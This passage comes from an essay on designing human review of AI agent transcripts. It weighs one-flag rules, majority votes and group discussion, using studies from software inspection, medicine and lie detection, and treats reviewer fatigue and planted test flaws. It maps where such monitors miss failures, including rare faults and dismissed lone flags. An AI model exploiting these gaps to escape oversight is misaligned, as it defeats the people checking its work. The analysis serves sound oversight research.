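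A simple statistical classifier did better after training on the same 100 examples, but it used the model's internal activations, which the students couldn't see. Chan and colleagues didn't test votes or discussion. Either might have removed some careless errors, but neither would have given the students those activations. If a company's reviewers can't see the activations either, a better tool will probably help more than another reviewer or a group discussion.

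### Confirming or dismissing a flag

Meetings seem more useful after somebody has flagged a possible problem. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with software teams, meetings significantly reduced the number of false alarms, an effect Porter also credits to them. In the screening example, discussion is also meant to keep the real finds, but Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl warn in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings* that inspection meetings may lose real faults as well as false ones.

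A study of eye doctors provides some evidence that discussion can catch problems a majority vote misses. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists separately grade photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Their final grades put 210 of 1,813 photographs at moderate damage or worse. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and taking the majority of their separate grades would have caught 88%. They agreed on the other 25 only after discussion.

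In most of those 25 cases, one specialist had presumably seen the damage and persuaded the other two. According to the published rates, the three specialists raised about 37 false alarms between them, and at least 20 of those were on the ten photographs where the majority raised one. So there were fewer than 20 photographs on which a lone specialist reported moderate damage and then gave way. During discussion, the specialists therefore seem to have upheld more lone findings than they dismissed.

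The study can't show whether the specialists dismissed the right diagnoses, because it treats their consensus as the truth. If two of them wrongly talked the third out of a correct diagnosis, that diagnosis would count as a false alarm. They also didn't discuss photographs they had all agreed on, so any damage that all three missed would not appear in the figures. Measuring either error would have required an independent check, such as a different kind of scan.

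Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where the majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus. In 36% of these cases, the majority had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens that resemble disease. A doctor can settle either kind of dispute by showing a colleague the spot, much as Mara can open the log at step 412.

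People judging whether somebody is lying have less evidence to point to. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) report that people correctly identify 61% of truthful statements but only 48% of lies. At those rates, the one-flag rule would barely separate lies from truthful statements. If three people err independently, at least one will flag a lie 86% of the time, but at least one will also flag a truthful statement 77% of the time. The rule worked in the screening example only because each reviewer rarely flagged a clean transcript.

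Discussion did somewhat better in experiments by Klein and Epley (2015), who compared individuals with groups of three watching the same videos. Groups identified 63.9% of lies and individuals 51.2%, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*. Combining people's separate judgments without discussion gave an accuracy of only 54%, close to the 52% that Condorcet's formula predicts for a majority of three independent voters who are each right 51.2% of the time. The advantage of discussion was smaller for high-stakes lies, with groups at 53.2% and individuals at 48.7%, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015).

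The groups were about as good as individuals at recognising truthful statements, so they had not simply become more suspicious. *Individual and small group accuracy* (Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues, 2004) had found the same pattern with groups of six, whose members wrote down private judgments before deliberating. But other studies found no group advantage. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues) lists one that tested pairs and another that tested groups of three to six, although the second used only two speakers.

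Hamlin and colleagues tested 250 people on 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Participants judged each account, then judged it again after reading the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants. A control group read no other opinions. Among those who read 13 opinions, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 64.3% on the invented accounts and from 63.6% to 67.9% overall. The benefit did not grow significantly with the number of opinions.

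Participants might have done better by counting votes. The researchers had chosen accounts that about 60% of people judge correctly. If 13 independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 77% of the time, well above the 67.9% that participants managed after reading the reasons. This is consistent with Klein and Epley's result, because votes help when most people judge an account correctly, but most reviewers miss a subtle failure, so it takes evidence or argument to change the verdict.

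The benefit of talking doesn't seem to come only from extra time. In *Thinking together*, people recognised fake news more accurately after a brief small-group discussion than after more time to think alone. But everyone in all of these studies saw the whole video or text, so the studies tested how well groups judge an item they are shown. That is closer to reviewing a flagged transcript than to searching for the flaw.

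### When only one person has flagged it

The discussion stage in the screening example would mostly deal with lone flags. Of the 67 flawed transcripts that somebody catches, 41 are flagged by only one reviewer, and so are 913 clean transcripts. If Mara's four colleagues know only that she flagged a transcript and they didn't, the chance that it is flawed is about 4%. They'd be right to doubt her, even without any pressure to conform. But if they dismissed every lone flag, they would catch only 26 of the 67 flawed transcripts, the same result as if the company had required two flags and held no discussions.

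Mara can still persuade the other reviewers by showing them evidence. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research in which the strength of the argument, rather than the speaker's confidence, predicted whether one correct person could persuade a mistaken majority. A reviewer who has only a vague sense that an agent's explanation is too smooth probably won't persuade anyone, even if she is right.

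Some reviewers who notice a failure may never report it. Inspection researchers use "meeting losses" to mean faults that somebody noticed while preparing but the team never recorded at the meeting. In one of Porter's earlier experiments with students, these losses offset what the meetings gained. Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that accusing someone of lying has social costs, especially if the accusation is mistaken. Flagging an AI agent may be less awkward than accusing a person, but a reviewer who wastes four colleagues' time can still annoy them. In the screening example, each reviewer makes 20 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, so even a conscientious reviewer's flags will be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

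Having reviewers write down their verdicts and reasons before the meeting, as in the mixed procedure, reduces both risks. The company should also avoid judging reviewers by how many of their flags turn out to be wrong. It could let the group dismiss a flag only by explaining the evidence behind it, for example by showing that the eleven deleted lines were duplicates. If the group can't do that and still disagrees with Mara, somebody outside the group can check the file.

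The experiments so far favour having reviewers search separately first, then discuss what they find. This resembles voting first and discussing the contested items, except that a single flag is enough to start a discussion. The software studies support the separate search fairly well. Support for the discussion stage is weaker, because the eye specialists' consensus was itself the standard for correctness, the lie-detection results are mixed, and the small models that reviewed agents with hidden goals were tested only on innocent transcripts that were easy to clear.

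### Rare faults and fading attention

All of these figures assume that reviewers stay alert. In the screening example, each reviewer notices a real flaw once in every 500 transcripts, or once in 33 hours of reading at four minutes per transcript. UK AISI raises this problem in its agenda and adds that auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

When reviewers' attention fades, a majority rule loses a much larger share of its catches than a one-flag rule. If each reviewer's chance of noticing a flaw falls from 20% to 10%, the share of flaws caught falls from 67% to 41% under the one-flag rule and from 5.8% to 0.9% under the majority rule. The majority rule loses more because three tired reviewers must notice the same flaw.

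Reviewers may also read less carefully because they know that four other people will see the same transcript. Hamlin and colleagues list this tendency, known as social loafing, among the problems of unstructured groups. Some loafing is tolerable under the one-flag rule, because five reviewers who each notice 10% of flaws together still catch twice as many as one careful reviewer who notices 20%. The panel loses its advantage only when each member's rate falls to about 4.4%. Giving each reviewer a different part of the record would discourage loafing, but then one inattentive reviewer could miss every flaw in their part.

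False alarms become harder to manage as flaws become rarer. With 10 flawed transcripts in 10,000 instead of 100, the one-flag rule catches about seven and raises 960 false alarms. If reviewers then discuss the flags and confirm or dismiss them at the assumed rates, six flawed transcripts and 48 false alarms remain. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of flags in a row may start to dismiss them by habit. The 90% confirmation rate could then fall, and each flaw dismissed is a bigger loss when there are so few to find.

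Planted transcripts with known flaws, which a developer can already use to score reviewers, might help with both problems. Adding 400 of them to the original 10,000 raises the share with a flaw from 1% to nearly 5% and takes 133 extra reviewer-hours. Reviewers then encounter flaws more often, and the company can compare how much they miss at the beginning and end of a shift. It should also send some of the planted flaws through the discussion stage without telling the group which ones they are, because a group that expects every flag to be false needs the practice as much as the people searching do.
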